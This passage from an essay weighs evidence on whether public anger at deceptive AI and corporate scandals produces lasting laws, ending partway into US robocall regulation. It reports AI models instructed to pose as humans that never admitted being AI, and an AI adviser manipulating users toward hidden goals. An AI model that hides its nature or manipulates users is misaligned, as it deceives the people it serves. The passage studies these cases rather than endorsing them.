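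Together, the experiments make it likely that scandal stories increase demand for rules, at least briefly. The increase is usually small, and whether it appears at all depends on the country, the company and the timing. Even a small increase is enough to matter in a closely divided legislature.

### When the deceiver is a machine

The Cambridge Analytica and bank cases involved misused data and mistreated customers, not people who mistook a machine for a person. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports the closest experiment on machine deception in politics. Some of its 1,985 American participants read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, for instance with faked recordings of candidates or large numbers of bots. Others read about campaigns that used AI for routine office work or for contacting voters, and a control group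 read nothing. Learning about the deceptive uses increased support for stricter AI regulation, including a ban on AI development.

In a separate experiment with 4,451 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants that Democrats had used AI deceptively and others that Republicans had. Neither party became significantly less popular, even among its opponents. Supporters may have excused their own party, and opponents may have already disliked it too much for the news to lower their opinion.

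People wanted to restrict the technology but didn't punish the party that had misused it. This is a problem for the self-correction argument, because the legislators who would have to pass the rules belong to those same parties and lose nothing by deceiving people. The restrictions people wanted were also much broader than the offence. Jungherr and colleagues worry that this could lead to sweeping rules that stifle useful applications. I expect it to be at least as common that people call for a ban no legislature would pass and get no rules at all.

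### Finding out afterwards

Learning that you have just fallen for a deception is different from reading about one. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*. They showed 948 people in Britain public figures' answers from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and ChatGPT's imitations of the same speakers. Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, and the researchers then revealed which were which.

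More than 90% of participants said learning about the deception didn't change their opinions about AI in public debate or the need to regulate it. Those who did change their minds saw more need for regulation, but they also had a higher opinion of AI's contribution to debates. Of the 248 people who left a comment, 62 wanted regulation, especially rules on transparency. Only 17 mentioned fear, shock or worry, and 16 were pleasantly surprised or amazed. However, over 85% of participants thought any use of AI in debates should be made explicit, so it's possible that many wanted disclosure before they learned about the deception.

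The deception in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* was more personal. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. After the reveal, one participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That sounds more like loss than anger, though the researchers didn't measure either. Once they knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, because nearly all the participants who had briefly been suspicious during the week had talked themselves out of it. Such hindsight may add to the self-blame that deceived people often feel.

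Even people who learn about a manipulation while it is happening seldom express anger. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, 238 people chatted with an AI adviser while the screen displayed its manipulative tactics and hidden motives. They sent 1,927 messages, of which 13 were hostile. About 40% offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the adviser's motives. This doesn't prove that the participants were calm, since they may have seen little point in expressing anger to a chatbot, but it suggests that discovery often leads to argument or indifference.

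Research ethics partly explain these mild reactions. An ethics board approved the week-long experiment because its risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, and the researchers had to explain the deception as soon as the experiment ended. No board would let researchers take someone's savings or impersonate their daughter in distress, so the experiments exclude the deceptions most likely to enrage people. Their findings therefore apply better to cases like Anna, the furniture chain's undisclosed phone bot, than to scams that ruin people.

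### Surprise without deception

People may also want rules because a machine impresses them. In *Shaping Opinion* (Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), 120 teenagers watched three AI characters debate disinformation for 25 minutes and then take questions. Another 25 adults watched a different debate. The audience knew the speakers were machines, which appeared on screen as plain geometric shapes.

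Teenagers who were surprised that an AI could have "opinions" wanted stricter laws than those who weren't, by 0.43 standard deviations. Teenagers who used words like "useful" or "interesting" for the experience also wanted more regulation than those who found it "weird" or "boring", by 0.65 standard deviations. Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues conclude that smooth, competent AI alarms people more than clumsy AI does.

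This is weak evidence. The study had no control group, and the surprised teenagers may have differed from the others before the debate began. Both comparisons barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the AI characters was a legislator who argued for rules, so hearing the arguments may have created some of the demand. When the teenagers chose a priority for AI policy, as many moved away from strict limits as moved towards them.

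If the result holds up, it complicates the claim that anger accounts for nearly all of a scandal's effect. The British participants who came to want more regulation after seeing ChatGPT's imitations also thought more highly of the technology, which also suggests that anger isn't the only cause. But surprise at a machine's abilities should wear off as people get used to them, so demand for rules that depends on surprise might fade even if people never accept being deceived.

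### What disclosure costs the deployer

A company may lose by revealing its hidden bot, even though disclosure is the obvious remedy. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, people who chatted with a manipulative adviser without any warnings moved 15.3 points towards its hidden objective on a 100-point scale, while those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points. The warnings removed 78% of the adviser's value to anyone using it to persuade people. They were unusually thorough because the researchers had programmed the adviser to record its own tactics, and a company would be unlikely to volunteer that much information.

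The wording of a disclosure also matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had about 1,500 people discuss policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some first saw a label identifying it as AI, some saw a disclosure of its persuasive intent, and some saw neither. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The AI label added little information, because 98% of the people who saw neither notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label recalled it afterwards, compared with 79% for the disclosure of intent.

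A company that has to disclose something therefore has a reason to disclose that its bot is an AI rather than that the bot is trying to sell something. The AI label corrects a false belief when people think the bot is human, but if they already know it is a bot, the company can comply with the rule without revealing the bot's purpose.

Whether a company discloses voluntarily depends on what it gains by hiding the bot and what it expects to lose if people find out. Hiding pays if

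g > p × L

where g is the extra profit from not disclosing, p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose that Anna earns the furniture chain an extra $100,000 a year by passing as human, and that the chance of exposure is 10% a year. Exposure would have to cost the chain more than $1 million before honesty paid. The American political parties lost no measurable popularity when voters learned of their deceptions, so for them L may be close to zero. Shops could fare worse, because it is easier to change furniture shops than political parties.

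Competition makes voluntary disclosure even harder, because a chain that identifies its bot may lose sales to chains that don't. A law that binds all of them removes that disadvantage, so an honest company might welcome it. Honest companies also suffer from other people's deceptions. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, participants' trust in AI assistants in general fell after they dealt with a single manipulative one. But a company that makes more money by hiding its bot than it loses from that distrust will still oppose the law or lobby for a notice that few customers will read.

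Hiding a bot is also technically easy. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that had been told to keep up a human persona. Each model was asked five versions of the question of whether it was an AI, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that it was. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. But if a company can hide its bot with one line of instructions, a disclosure rule needs somebody to check whether bots comply.

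## Surveys and sales figures on how long anger lasts

Most of the experiments recorded people's opinions within minutes of their discovering a deception, but a legislature usually needs months to pass a law. To learn whether anger lasts that long, researchers have to question the same people again later or look at what customers do with their money. The most useful studies concern a crypto exchange and a carmaker.

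### The FTX panel

Before-and-after studies of scandals are hard to plan because nobody knows when a scandal will happen. In 2020, a group of political scientists surveyed people in six countries about their politics and their views on regulation. Research assistants then watched the news for corporate misconduct big enough for the public to notice. In November 2022, the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, owing up to $8 billion. The researchers resurveyed 2,036 of their American respondents within weeks, and 1,679 of those again about three months later, in March 2023.

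The researchers identified who had noticed the scandal by asking which of five events had recently been in the news. Two-thirds correctly picked FTX. They averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale of support for regulating cryptocurrency, compared with 3.68 for those who hadn't noticed. The 0.08 gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it grew once the researchers controlled for income, news habits and political knowledge.

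This small average concealed a partisan split. Democrats who knew about the scandal supported regulation 0.19 points more than Democrats who didn't, while Republicans who knew about it supported regulation 0.21 points less than other Republicans. In a poll by the Economist and YouGov, 70% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, should be convicted. But 41% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats blamed the collapse on the moral failings of the company's executives, while 14% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation. Someone who blames the executives will want them punished but may see no need for new rules.

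People's choice of news probably contributed to the split. The *New York Times* and MSNBC focused more on regulation, while the *Wall Street Journal* and Fox News focused more on morality. Among right-leaning people who learned of the scandal from a left-leaning outlet, 26% blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12% of those who learned of it from a right-leaning one. However, conservatives who read the *New York Times* may already have differed from other conservatives.

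In March and April 2023 the researchers also ran an experiment on 968 other Americans, who read an article about either FTX or Office Depot. The FTX article raised support for crypto regulation by 0.11 points, but the partisan pattern was reversed. Support rose by 0.23 points among Republicans and didn't change among Democrats.

The researchers hadn't predicted this. They attribute it to the text that everyone in the experiment read, which had no logo and combined material from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. It described how unclear rules had made the fraud possible, an argument that many Republicans may not have seen in their usual news. Democrats' scores also had less room to rise, because they started at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for Republicans. The pattern was the same among participants who had been unaware of the scandal, which counts against the explanation that Democrats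 had already heard the argument.

If this is right, the demand for rules after a deception depends partly on which explanation people hear. Suppose a newspaper exposes Anna, the furniture chain's undisclosed phone bot. If readers learn that a dishonest manager was responsible, they may be satisfied when the chain fires him. They may want a new law if they learn instead that none required the bot to identify itself.

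The panel shows that opinions about a scandal can last for months, since the March survey found the same partisan pattern as the first. It can't show how much demand for regulation the scandal created, or how much of that demand survived. The researchers wrote their questions about crypto regulation only after FTX had collapsed, so they had no earlier answers for comparison. Both follow-up surveys instead compared people who had noticed the scandal with people who hadn't, and those groups already differed in other ways. The comparison also concerned opinions on regulation, which people can hold long after they stop being angry.

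The story also hadn't gone away by March. Bankman-Fried had been arrested in December and Congress had held hearings, so the second survey didn't test what happens when coverage stops. The scandal didn't lead to a rush to regulate crypto. Prosecutors won a conviction against Bankman-Fried under existing law, and he received a 25-year sentence.

### Customers who came back

Volkswagen's cheating software let millions of diesel cars pass pollution tests while they emitted up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. When the scandal broke in 2015, some observers wondered whether the company would survive. *When guilt fades* (Valletta, Parrotta and colleagues, 2026) uses new car registrations in 19 countries to compare sales of the affected models with sales of other cars. Sales of the affected models fell by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points more where people cared more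 about the environment, as in Canada and Britain, than where they cared less, but sales had largely recovered within a year.

Many of the buyers who avoided those models stayed with the company. Some chose a smaller Volkswagen, such as a Polo instead of a Golf, and others chose another of the group's brands, such as a Škoda Octavia instead of a Passat. If angry customers switch to a company's other products, exposure costs the company less than people would expect from the headlines.

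Valletta and colleagues also tested whether buyers reacted more strongly in societies that strictly enforce their norms, and found no significant effect. This suggests that buyers were punishing the pollution more than the cheating, although comparisons between countries can't show what individual buyers were thinking. A deception that caused no pollution might have cost Volkswagen even less.

The recovery doesn't prove that people forgave the company. A driver could still resent Volkswagen and buy a Golf because she liked the price or believed the newer cars were clean. The researchers think the company's turn to electric vehicles probably helped as well. The rules that followed the scandal did not depend on customers staying away.

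Leaving a social network is harder than switching cars, because a user's friends stay behind. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, people campaigned under the slogan "Delete Facebook", but the company's own count of daily users worldwide still rose that year, which rules out a mass exodus. However, growth in one country can hide departures in another, and someone who cuts her use from three hours a day to five minutes is still a daily user.

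Yet that same year, California's legislature quickly passed a privacy law. So customers who stay aren't necessarily content. They may even want a law more than those who leave, because they can't easily protect themselves by leaving. Sales and user counts are therefore better evidence about whether embarrassment will make a company behave better than about whether voters will accept new rules.

### Steady majorities for AI rules

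Americans are using AI more and still distrust it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November 2025, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults now use chatbots every day, but more people expect AI's effects on them and on society to be bad than good.

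The share who think AI is moving too fast has stayed fairly steady in 2026:

- It was 60% of registered voters in a poll by Fox News early in the year.
- It was 63% of adults in February, as reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- It was 71% of Americans in early May, according to YouGov (2026).
- It was 64% of adults in late September, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which presents a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a research partnership between the Associated Press and NORC.

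The questions differed, so the higher figure in May may not reflect a real change. If people were growing comfortable with AI as they used it, as Hartzog's account of habituation predicts, the share should eventually fall, and so far it hasn't. But AI also advanced quickly during those months, so people could have got used to the previous year's chatbots and still objected to the newer ones.

Support for rules is broader still. About 8 in 10 of the 2,140 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Large majorities in both parties agreed. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns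 Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. This is a little harder than telling a pollster that you want safety. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety held in every country except China, where it was not statistically significant. People on the left and right did not differ.

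Voters agree on the need for rules but not on who should write them. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In the network's early 2026 poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and that share has changed little since 2023.

Researchers disagree about whether this distrust of government weakens demand for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, in a 2023 American survey, that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation, but they asked only whether AI "requires regulation". A person can agree with that while doubting that her own government would regulate AI well.

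All of these polls are about AI in general, and much of the concern is about jobs and losing control of the technology. A truck driver who wants rules because he expects a machine to replace him may not care whether a chatbot pretends to be a person. The steady majorities are good evidence that Americans would accept AI rules, but much weaker evidence that discovered deceptions created the demand for them, since support that barely changes from month to month doesn't look like the result of any particular scandal.

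### Why a majority may move no legislator

People who want a rule may still vote on other issues. Another AP-NORC poll, on October 8–12, 2026, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. According to EconoTimes, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. The share naming AI is large, but respondents could name as many issues as they liked.

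When voters have to choose a single most important issue, most choose something other than AI. On election day, about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). So only about 3 in 10 chose any other issue, including health care, the war and AI.

Legislators' advisers rated AI even lower. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey published that spring, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. 6% named AI or data centers, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. The staffers may have underestimated how much voters would care about AI by the autumn, but legislators who rely on their advice will act as if it were correct.

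A simple calculation shows why a popular rule can be bad politics. Backing a rule gains a legislator votes only if

s × a > o × b

where s is the number of voters who support the rule, a is the fraction of them who would change their vote over it, and o and b are the same figures for opponents. Imagine a district where 80,000 voters want bots to identify themselves and 20,000 don't. If 1% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, backing the rule gains 800 votes. If 5% of the opponents would switch, perhaps because they run businesses that use such bots, it loses 1,000. The legislator ends up 200 votes worse off for supporting something that four in five constituents want, even before the industry spends any money on the campaign.

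The calculation changes if a scandal makes people care more. If 3% of the supporters would now switch, backing the rule gains 2,400 votes and is worthwhile. Culpepper and Lee's theory of latent opinion predicts this kind of change, and in their four-country experiment, an article about a scandal did make technology regulation more important to readers. Low salience before a scandal is therefore not evidence against the self-correction argument, but the higher salience must last long enough for a law to pass.

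Polling on gun policy is a rare measurement of how long public anger lasts, although it has nothing to do with deception. Shortly after the mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of American voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. Four months later, 38% did (Gallup, 2022). Congress had passed a gun violence law in June, while concern was still high, and the law may have caused part of the decline by persuading some voters that the problem had been dealt with. Few deceptions will shock people as much as the murder of schoolchildren, and a bill that takes more than a few months to pass may come after public concern has faded.

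Voters who are angry about AI but trust neither party also have no obvious way to turn that anger into a vote for rules. In the September AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on the issue, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, as Labow reports.

People may feel more strongly about data centers than about any other part of AI policy. Gallup reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center nearby, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Large majorities of voters took the same view in the November exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Before the election, 30% of registered voters had told Gallup that data center construction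 was extremely important to their vote. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac quoted by EconoTimes, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

Legislators who want to respond to anger about AI can win more votes by restricting data center construction than by requiring bots to identify themselves. A data center's neighbours can see it, know one another and attend the same planning meeting, while the people fooled by a bot are scattered and many don't know it happened.

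## Counts across many scandals and AI incidents

The Snowden leaks, the Goldman Sachs hearing and the Cambridge Analytica scandal are famous partly because laws followed them. Anyone who judges by such cases will probably overestimate how often backlash leads to laws. Suppose 100 deceptions cause an outcry and ten of them lead to a law. Suppose also that people remember nine of those ten, because the law keeps people talking about them, but only nine of the other 90. Half of the 18 remembered scandals led to a law, although only one in ten of all the scandals did.

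No list includes deceptions that nobody has discovered. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. Whistle-blowers repeatedly tried to alert the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the press, but neither took a critical interest until 2008, when the market downturn forced Madoff to liquidate his funds. Without the downturn, the fraud might have continued for years.

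Some laws credited to a scandal would have passed without it. The GDPR was already in committee before Snowden's leaks, and senators were close to a deal on Dodd-Frank before the Goldman hearing. To measure a scandal's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by comparing it with similar places or years that had no scandal.

### Two centuries of corporate scandals

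Hail and colleagues compared corporate scandals with new regulation. Their research assistants searched leading newspapers in 26 countries, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found 2,244 scandals up to 2015, including false accounts, bribery, insider trading and investment schemes. They counted a case only if it caused a public outcry, so the data leave out misconduct that drew little anger. The researchers also collected 1,081 new rules on company accounts and investor protection.

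They then used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past scandals and past regulation together predict new regulation better than past regulation alone. For each country and year, they estimated the chance of a new rule from scandals and regulation in the previous three years, national income, inflation and the country itself. They also ran the test in the other direction, to see whether regulation predicts later scandals. Despite its name, the test can't prove causation, because one event can predict another without causing it.

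The table gives the estimated chance of a new regulation or scandal in a given year, depending on what happened in the three years before.

| Outcome and predictor | Predictor absent in all three years | Predictor present in all three years |
|---|---|---|
| New regulation, after scandals | 16% | 22% |
| New regulation, after regulation | 15% | 31% |
| New scandal, after regulation | 21% | 35% |
| New scandal, after scandals | 16% | 52% |

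Scandals did tend to come before regulation, but three years of them raised the chance of a new rule by only six percentage points. Countries with no recent scandal still had a 16% chance each year. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one new rule within three years would be

1 − 0.84³ ≈ 41%

Even if scandals had no effect, a historian who looked for a new rule in the three years after each one would find one about four times in ten.

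Past regulation predicted new regulation better than scandals did. This fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists work on proposals for years whether or not the public is paying attention. It may also mean that early rules were inadequate and needed amending.

The link from scandals to regulation is also fragile. It nearly disappears when the researchers control for trends that affect every country in the same year. When they count only accounting scandals and accounting rules, it disappears once they control for income and inflation. With fewer cases, any link is harder to detect, but the result may also mean that scandals lead to rules about something other than what caused the outcry. The self-correction argument depends on scandals leading to rules that address the deception itself.

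The link between scandals and regulation appears only from the end of the Second World War to 1970. After that, both scandals and rules were so common that few quiet years were left for comparison. Britain had only six years without a corporate scandal between 1970 and 2015. Regulators may also have started reacting faster. In either case, there is least evidence on whether scandals cause regulation for the period most like the present.

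The data on durability are slightly more encouraging. Alongside the 1,081 new rules, Hail and colleagues found only 12 clear cases in which a government repealed a rule or substantially loosened it. But they didn't track enforcement, so some of the surviving rules may have had little effect.

### Why scandals also follow rules

Effective regulation should make scandals rarer. Hail and colleagues found that scandals became more common after regulation in 15 of the 26 countries, and significantly rarer in none. They conclude that their results "cast doubt on the effectiveness of regulation from a public interest view". Companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rules don't cover, officials may fail to enforce the rules, or the rules may backfire.

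A more favourable explanation, which the researchers also consider, is that rules make misconduct easier to identify. In the 1970s, the public learned that American companies such as Lockheed had bribed foreign politicians. In 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which criminalized bribes that companies had treated as a normal business expense. The SEC brought eight cases under the act in its first ten years and more than 50 in its first twenty. Those cases show that the law was being used, but anyone judging it by the number of scandals would think it had failed.

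The same could happen with bots. A disclosure law would turn the furniture chain's practice of passing off its phone bot Anna as human from an annoyance into a violation, which makes a better newspaper story. A rise in reported deceptions might then mean that more people were looking for them.

It is also possible that neither causes the other. Britain passed a railway regulation act in 1844, just before a speculative boom called the Railway Mania. Parliament and the speculators may both have been responding to the rapid growth of the railways. Fast-growing AI companies could likewise attract new laws and scandals at about the same time. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart, so their data don't show that regulation is useless.

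### Gun laws after mass shootings

Public outrage can make legislators act without determining what they do. The best evidence comes from American gun policy, although it has nothing to do with deception. Nobody can predict which state will have a mass shooting in a given year, so the states without one give a fair idea of what would have happened in the others had there been no shooting.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. About one in six became law. A mass shooting led to a 15% increase in the number of gun bills in that state the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. More television news coverage was associated with more bills.

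However, mass shootings had no significant effect overall on the number of laws that tightened gun control. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, they roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened it. After the mass shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state passed a law that let teachers carry guns in schools, and the legislators who supported it could say they had responded to the shooting.

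The deadliest shootings may be different. After shootings that killed at least ten people, legislatures under both parties passed significantly more laws tightening gun control, but this finding rests on only 11 cases. The study also excludes many laws because the people who classified them disagreed about what the laws did. And because it compares states with each other, it misses any nationwide response to a shooting.

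Machine deception is less divisive than guns. Millions of Americans want looser gun laws, but hardly anyone campaigns for bots to be allowed to deceive them. A more likely danger, which the AI Now Institute warns of, is a weak federal disclosure law that stops states from requiring more. A count of bills would include such a law as a response to public anger, even though it might leave people with less protection than before.

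Organisation may also affect the direction. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control campaigners to be better informed and "ready to promote specific policies" when future shootings occurred. Birkland identified much the same condition in his work on focusing events.

The study also shows that the legislative response depends little on total harm. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of gun deaths. The researchers' rough estimate is that about 125 deaths in separate gun homicides would prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. If legislators treat deception similarly, one dramatic case could matter more to them than many small ones that fool more people in total.

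### What happens after AI incidents

AI incidents are a closer match for machine deception than corporate fraud or gun violence, and several groups keep databases of them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases and obtained 9,705 entries, including some duplicates. They used a language model to list the responses described in one news article per entry and sort them into categories.

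For 2,803 entries, or 29%, the model found no response. The researchers classified 6,893 of the rest and reported results separately for each database. As a share of all the entries, their figures imply that:

- Between 24% and 32% mentioned legal, regulatory or law-enforcement action.
- Between 14% and 18% mentioned a restriction on the product or its use.
- Between 2% and 3% mentioned that those responsible had denied the problem or avoided dealing with it.

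An entry could fall into more than one category. The high legal figure includes private lawsuits and arrests. Two of the databases allow a narrower count, and in each, about 17% of entries mentioned action by governments or regulators outside the courts, such as investigations, fines and new legal requirements. This isn't the share that led to a restriction, because an investigation can end without one.

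The 29% with no response is also uncertain. Some of those articles may not have described an AI incident. Others may have appeared before the response, since the researchers generally used the first article linked to each incident. That article would not mention a law passed a year later. But newspapers are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet software fix, which inflates the share of legal responses.

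The figures also don't show whether a response lasted. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data after a breach exposed users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and restored the service that spring. The ban had real effects, but it was brief. Companies can also go back on their promises. After readers found errors in its AI-generated articles, the technology news site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to generate them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

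### Anger without a culprit

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined one of these databases, which then held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports. Its editors marked responses to only 48 incidents, or 5%, but they didn't begin marking them until 2023, so an unmarked incident may still have drawn a response. Most of the 163 reports marked as responses were reactions from victims, legislators and others, or comments that companies gave when journalists or officials approached them. Only five were official statements that companies volunteered.

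Richards and colleagues found some evidence that reactions are stronger when nobody knows whom to blame. Incidents in which both the maker and the user of the AI system were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with marked responses. Four-fifths of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI.

In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police investigation stalled because nobody could produce the images. Parents organised meetings, and a 14-year-old victim started a charity and lobbied in Washington. State legislators promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues think the lack of a legal remedy drove much of this response.

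Their explanation fits the reaction to FTX's collapse, which suggested that people may see less need for new rules when they have a culprit to punish. They may notice a gap in the law if there is no culprit.

But the Westfield case is mainly about sexual abuse. The girls would have had nearly as much reason to be angry if every image had been labeled fake. The database's 44 scam incidents, almost all of which used deepfakes, are closer to pure machine deception. In one, scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt persuaded a French woman to send them $850,000. Richards and colleagues don't report how many of the 44 led to a new rule. Fraud was already illegal, so in many of these cases the problem was catching the scammers.

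### Incidents as information

Incidents can also lead to regulation without much anger. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators learn from accidents how a complicated technology fails, which makes effective rules possible. By 1966, for example, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Safety policy had concentrated on preventing collisions through better roads and better driving. Regulators now began to accept that some collisions were inevitable and to require cars that protected the people inside, with seat belts and later airbags.

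This kind of correction is slower than the self-correction argument implies. Cars had been killing people since the late nineteenth century. Lupo's examples also come from industries that are now heavily regulated, such as aviation and nuclear power, so they have the same selection problem as famous scandals. For AI, Lupo examined three databases, with 430 cases, 871 cases and 2,052 reports, to see what regulators could learn. Lupo doesn't count how many of those incidents led to a legal restriction, a product change or nothing.

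None of these datasets isolates machine deception. The categories in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* describe responses, so a chatbot that posed as a person can be in the same category as a data breach or a lawyer's invented citations. The databases also depend on news reports. The one that Richards and colleagues studied relies mostly on reports in English, and a few contributors supplied many of its entries. These datasets therefore can't be used to calculate how often backlash against deceptive machines leads to lasting restrictions.

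A better count would list deceptions as they came to light, before anyone knew which would become famous. Researchers would record whether people were angry about the deception itself, then check whether a lasting rule followed. They would also need comparable places where the same practice caused no scandal.

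## Robocalls and the laws against them since 1991

Nobody has counted how often public anger at machine deception leads to lasting restrictions, but the U.S. robocall law is old enough to show what can happen after such a law passes. A robocall is a telephone call that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Congress restricted robocalls in 1991 because people were furious about them. The law is still in force, but Americans receive more than four billion robocalls a month.

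### A law against being interrupted

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, considered the problem in 1980 and 1986 and decided both times to do nothing. Complaints kept rising, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. 102-178*, and Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill in July 1991. The FCC's chairman, Alfred Sikes, still doubted that the country needed sweeping legislation. Congress passed the bill anyway, and it became law on December 20.

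The *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* lists public anger among its reasons. More than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans every day, and many consumers were "outraged over the proliferation of intrusive, nuisance calls". Over half the states had their own laws, which telemarketers evaded by calling from other states. Congress named no scandal in its findings, and the anger seems to have built up call by call, so a law of this kind doesn't always need a single event to prompt it.

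The 1991 law is good evidence that anger can produce legislation, but weaker evidence that anger at deception can. Congress's findings cite nuisance, lost privacy and blocked emergency lines, and never mention fraud. They also record that people disliked automated calls "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", so labeling the calls honestly would not have satisfied them. The law does include a small disclosure rule, which requires a recorded message to begin by stating who is calling and to give the caller's phone number or address.

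The Act bans calls to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms that use an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice, unless the person called has consented or there is an emergency. An autodialer is equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. The Act also bans most recorded-voice calls to homes without consent, but lets the FCC make exceptions. In *Statement Signing Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, Bush (1991) said he signed the bill because the FCC could use this flexibility to "preserve legitimate business practices".

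People who receive illegal robocalls can sue for $500 a call or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A court can raise the $500 to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. If the furniture chain played a recorded sale announcement to 10,000 mobile phones without permission, it could owe $5 million, or $15 million if it knowingly broke the law. Few customers would go to court over one call, but the total is enough to interest a lawyer. The Act doesn't cover Anna, the chain's undisclosed phone bot, because it only answers calls.

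### The Do Not Call Registry and false numbers

The 1991 Act allowed the FCC to set up a national list of people who didn't want sales calls, but the National Do Not Call Registry didn't open until 2003. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, runs it. Telemarketers must remove registered numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days, and a person who gets more than one illegal sales call from the same company within a year can sue. Charities, political fundraisers and pollsters are exempt. By September 2025 the registry held 258.5 million numbers, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

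Congress took another seven years to pass a law aimed at deception. The Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010, forbids callers to display a false number ("spoofing") if they intend to defraud or harm someone or wrongfully obtain something of value. Scammers often choose a number with the recipient's own area code, or one that belongs to a government agency. A doctor who calls from her own phone may still display her office's number.

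Complaints to the FCC roughly show how anger at interruption compares with anger at deception. In 2024 the agency received 73,028 complaints about sales calls to registered numbers and 29,180 about false caller ID, according to its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). One complaint can count in both categories. Interruption appears to bother more people, but the figures probably understate deception, since someone fooled by a false number may never find out.

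### How caller authentication works

In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act with broad support. The act let the FCC propose fines without first warning robocallers, gave it four years instead of one to act against intentional violations, and required phone companies to start authenticating callers' numbers. By then or soon after, deception and the harm it caused had become a larger part of complaints about robocalls. At a U.S. Congress (2025) hearing on robocalls, a House member put losses to robocall fraud at $25 billion a year and said that Americans were missing important calls because they ignored unknown numbers.

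The authentication system has the strained name STIR/SHAKEN. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes how it handles a call:

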